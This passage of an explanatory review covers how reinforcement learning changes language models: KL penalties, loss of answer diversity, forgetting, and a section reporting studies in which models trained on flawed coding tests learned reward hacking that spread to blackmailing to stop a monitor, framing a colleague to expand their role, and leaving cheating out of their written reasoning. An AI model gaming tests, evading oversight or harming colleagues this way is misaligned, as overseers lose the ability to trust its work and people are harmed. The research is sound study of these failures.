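Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They attribute the decline in the true score mainly to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model will keep giving them higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

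Like a reward model, a critic in offline reinforcement learning overrates actions it hasn't seen. The critic's errors can grow because it is trained on its own predictions, whereas optimizing against a fixed reward model exploits its existing errors without making them larger.

### Fewer kinds of answer

Reasoning models often train on problems in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and supply the reward. The main worry there is that the model ends up with very few ways of solving a problem, which is the nearest equivalent to saturation.

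In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly, a more drastic change than gradual narrowing. This happened with five training recipes and two families of models. Two of the recipes penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of distinct strategies, where a strategy is a group of solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. They find these groups by taking the dot product of the gradients for two solutions, the same kind of measure that Yue and colleagues used to explain diverging critics.

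They also proved that a KL penalty can't always prevent the loss. If the reward gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. In the example with three answers, the gap is 2, so its ratio to β is 2 when β is 1 and 8 when β is 0.25. Training that prompted several solution methods and balanced their progress avoided the drop and raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over the other recipes.

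Models can drop correct solutions that earn the full reward, although the formula for the optimum doesn't require it. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a real network may be unable to represent that ideal distribution. Putting nearly all its probability on one correct answer is much easier, and a small β favors this further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of solutions to the objective itself, because maximizing the average reward gives no credit for variety. By its account, a KL penalty only counteracts this effect and needs careful tuning.

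Earlier measurements are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning, using 256 answers to each question. The entropy of the final answers, a measure of their variety, fell noticeably at every level of difficulty. It fell even on questions that the original model almost never solved, where the trained model often settled on wrong answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a greater loss of entropy was associated with a poorer match between the model's confidence and its accuracy (poorer calibration), so some of the extra certainty is unjustified.

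*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), however, found no consistent loss of diversity. It measured how often at least one of five or ten attempts solved a problem, and that rate mostly improved with single-attempt accuracy. Five or ten attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the success rate over larger numbers of attempts can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. It also proves, in a simplified setting, that common algorithms without a KL penalty lose diversity.

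*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling success rate over many attempts doesn't reliably show whether a model has gained new abilities. It attributes the fall to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts almost certainly include a success, so more training on that problem can't widen the set of problems the model can solve.

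Reasoning training often makes answers less varied, but how much depends on the training recipe and how variety is measured, just as saturation rates did for simulated walkers. The drop in accuracy sets language models apart, since many controllers that used only full commands performed as well as ordinary ones.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of its earlier ability than imitation does. Forgetting is related to how far a model moves from its starting point, and one might expect reinforcement learning to move it further than imitation does, since it pushes toward whatever scores highest.

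The more recent paper, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy given answers, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is puzzling because supervised fine-tuning mostly punishes the model for missing any of the target answers, while reinforcement learning mostly punishes it for giving answers that the target lacks. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore ignore some good answers, and should be quicker to abandon old skills. In simulations with simple bell curves, supervised training caused less forgetting when the starting distribution had a single peak, but more when it had several, as a language model's distribution probably does.

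In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, the robot model from the earlier comparison with imitation, to pick up a can in simulation. The reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than the supervised ones.

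Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model, measured as the KL divergence on the new task. This distance explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71 percent for the language models. The classifier forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when it was trained on supervised labels chosen to minimize the distance. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the small distance, not from the rewards themselves.

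Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose B and C are both correct in the three-answer example. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps B and C in their original proportion of 29 to 1, and its KL divergence from the original model is 1.2. Supervised training on a dataset that contains only C would move the model by 4.6.

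These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning is inherently the more extreme method, but Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded success on the intended tasks, so the experiments don't show what happens with a faulty reward. A short distance doesn't guarantee safety either, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

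### When cheating on tests spreads

Programs that check code can have loopholes, and a model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. If this behavior carries over to new situations, the model could take drastic steps where training never rewarded them.

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with such loopholes. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. It rose only slightly on another set based on real software projects, and on single-turn tasks that state an exploitable grading rule. Models that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

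In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and for refusing them in their original form. After 60 steps of training, the share of harmful answers to new requests rewritten this way rose from 8 to 82 percent. The share rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, and hardly at all for ordinary requests. This resembles high gain, because a change of style reverses the response, but they deliberately trained the model to switch in this way. Learning the written rules beforehand slowed the change but did not prevent it.

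In 92 percent of harmful answers from the models that had learned the rules, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-20b without that preparation.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a few loopholes, which the prompt described. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, including how often the model attempted blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it fabricated a legal violation by a colleague to expand its own role. As the model learned to cheat, its score rose to between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

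The rise also largely disappeared when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. But giving the model 56,000 synthetic documents with the same message beforehand made the problem worse, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. This suggests that the spread depends on what the cheating means in context, not just on the rewarded outputs.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study with four open models and three strengths of KL penalty. Each model learned to cheat at most of these strengths, including with no penalty. Misbehaviour beyond cheating appeared in some models and tests but hardly at all in others. One model with 32 billion parameters framed a colleague in 27 percent of trials but gave misaligned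 answers to general questions only 1.2 percent of the time.

Results also varied between runs of a smaller model that had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents. It framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials in one run and 39 percent in another. With the stronger KL penalty, the models more often left their cheating out of the written reasoning that preceded it. Penalizing divergence from the starting model therefore didn't reliably prevent cheating, and may have made it harder to notice.

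Cheating spreads more reliably when it stays within coding. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models trained to cheat in a toy number game also cheated on standard programming problems, though less often on harder ones. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of exploits found about 35 percent of 13 new types when asked to look for them. When not asked, one model used exploits in about a quarter of cases and the other in fewer than 5 percent. The ability to cheat and the tendency to do so can evidently generalize by different amounts.

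Most of this behaviour is closer to goal misgeneralization than to thrashing, because a successful exploit requires working code and framing a colleague requires a plausible story. The experiments don't compare actions by how hard they would be to undo. They show that training on faulty rewards can make some drastic actions more common in new situations, but they don't show that unfamiliarity alone causes such actions.

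### Which mechanisms are the same

Controllers and language models are most alike in that training pushes both toward overrated outputs. A robot's critic, a chatbot's reward model and a faulty coding test can all give high scores to outputs that deserve low ones.

Penalties for departing from a reference policy also carry over, with the same weaknesses. A KL penalty doesn't directly control behaviour on prompts outside training, and conservative offline methods have the same limitation in unseen states. Both also discourage good options that are rare. If the reward of 3 for answer C were correct, a KL penalty with β = 1 would still leave 88 percent of the probability on worse answers.

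Pretraining changes how a model behaves on inputs where reinforcement learning gives no correction. The arm had only a random weight on its tilt sensor, but a language model given an unusual request after reinforcement learning still has most of what it learned from text. Updates on other prompts can alter its response, but they start from behaviour that already makes sense, so the model is more likely to do the wrong thing competently than to produce something meaningless.

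The growth that drives a motor command to its limit depends on inputs that can become larger than anything in training. Single tokens can't grow this way, because they all come from a fixed vocabulary. A new prompt is usually a new combination of familiar tokens, so it is more like an unfamiliar kitchen for the camera-based robot than a joint moving at three times its usual speed. Very long conversations are a possible exception, since positions beyond the training length are also new inputs.

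Language models use softmax rather than tanh. Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities and flattens near 0 and 1. With two possible answers, the reward signal for changing the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. At p = 0.99, this signal is only 4 percent of its value at p = 0.5, so a model that becomes certain too early corrects itself slowly, like the soccer agents stuck at their limits. However, softmax only limits the probability of an output and doesn't limit the damage that output can do.

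That difference also affects the safeguards. Halving a torque limit weakens every command, but making an agent less likely to choose a harmful command doesn't reduce the harm when it does choose it. The software around the agent has to limit its effects, for example by denying it permission to delete files.
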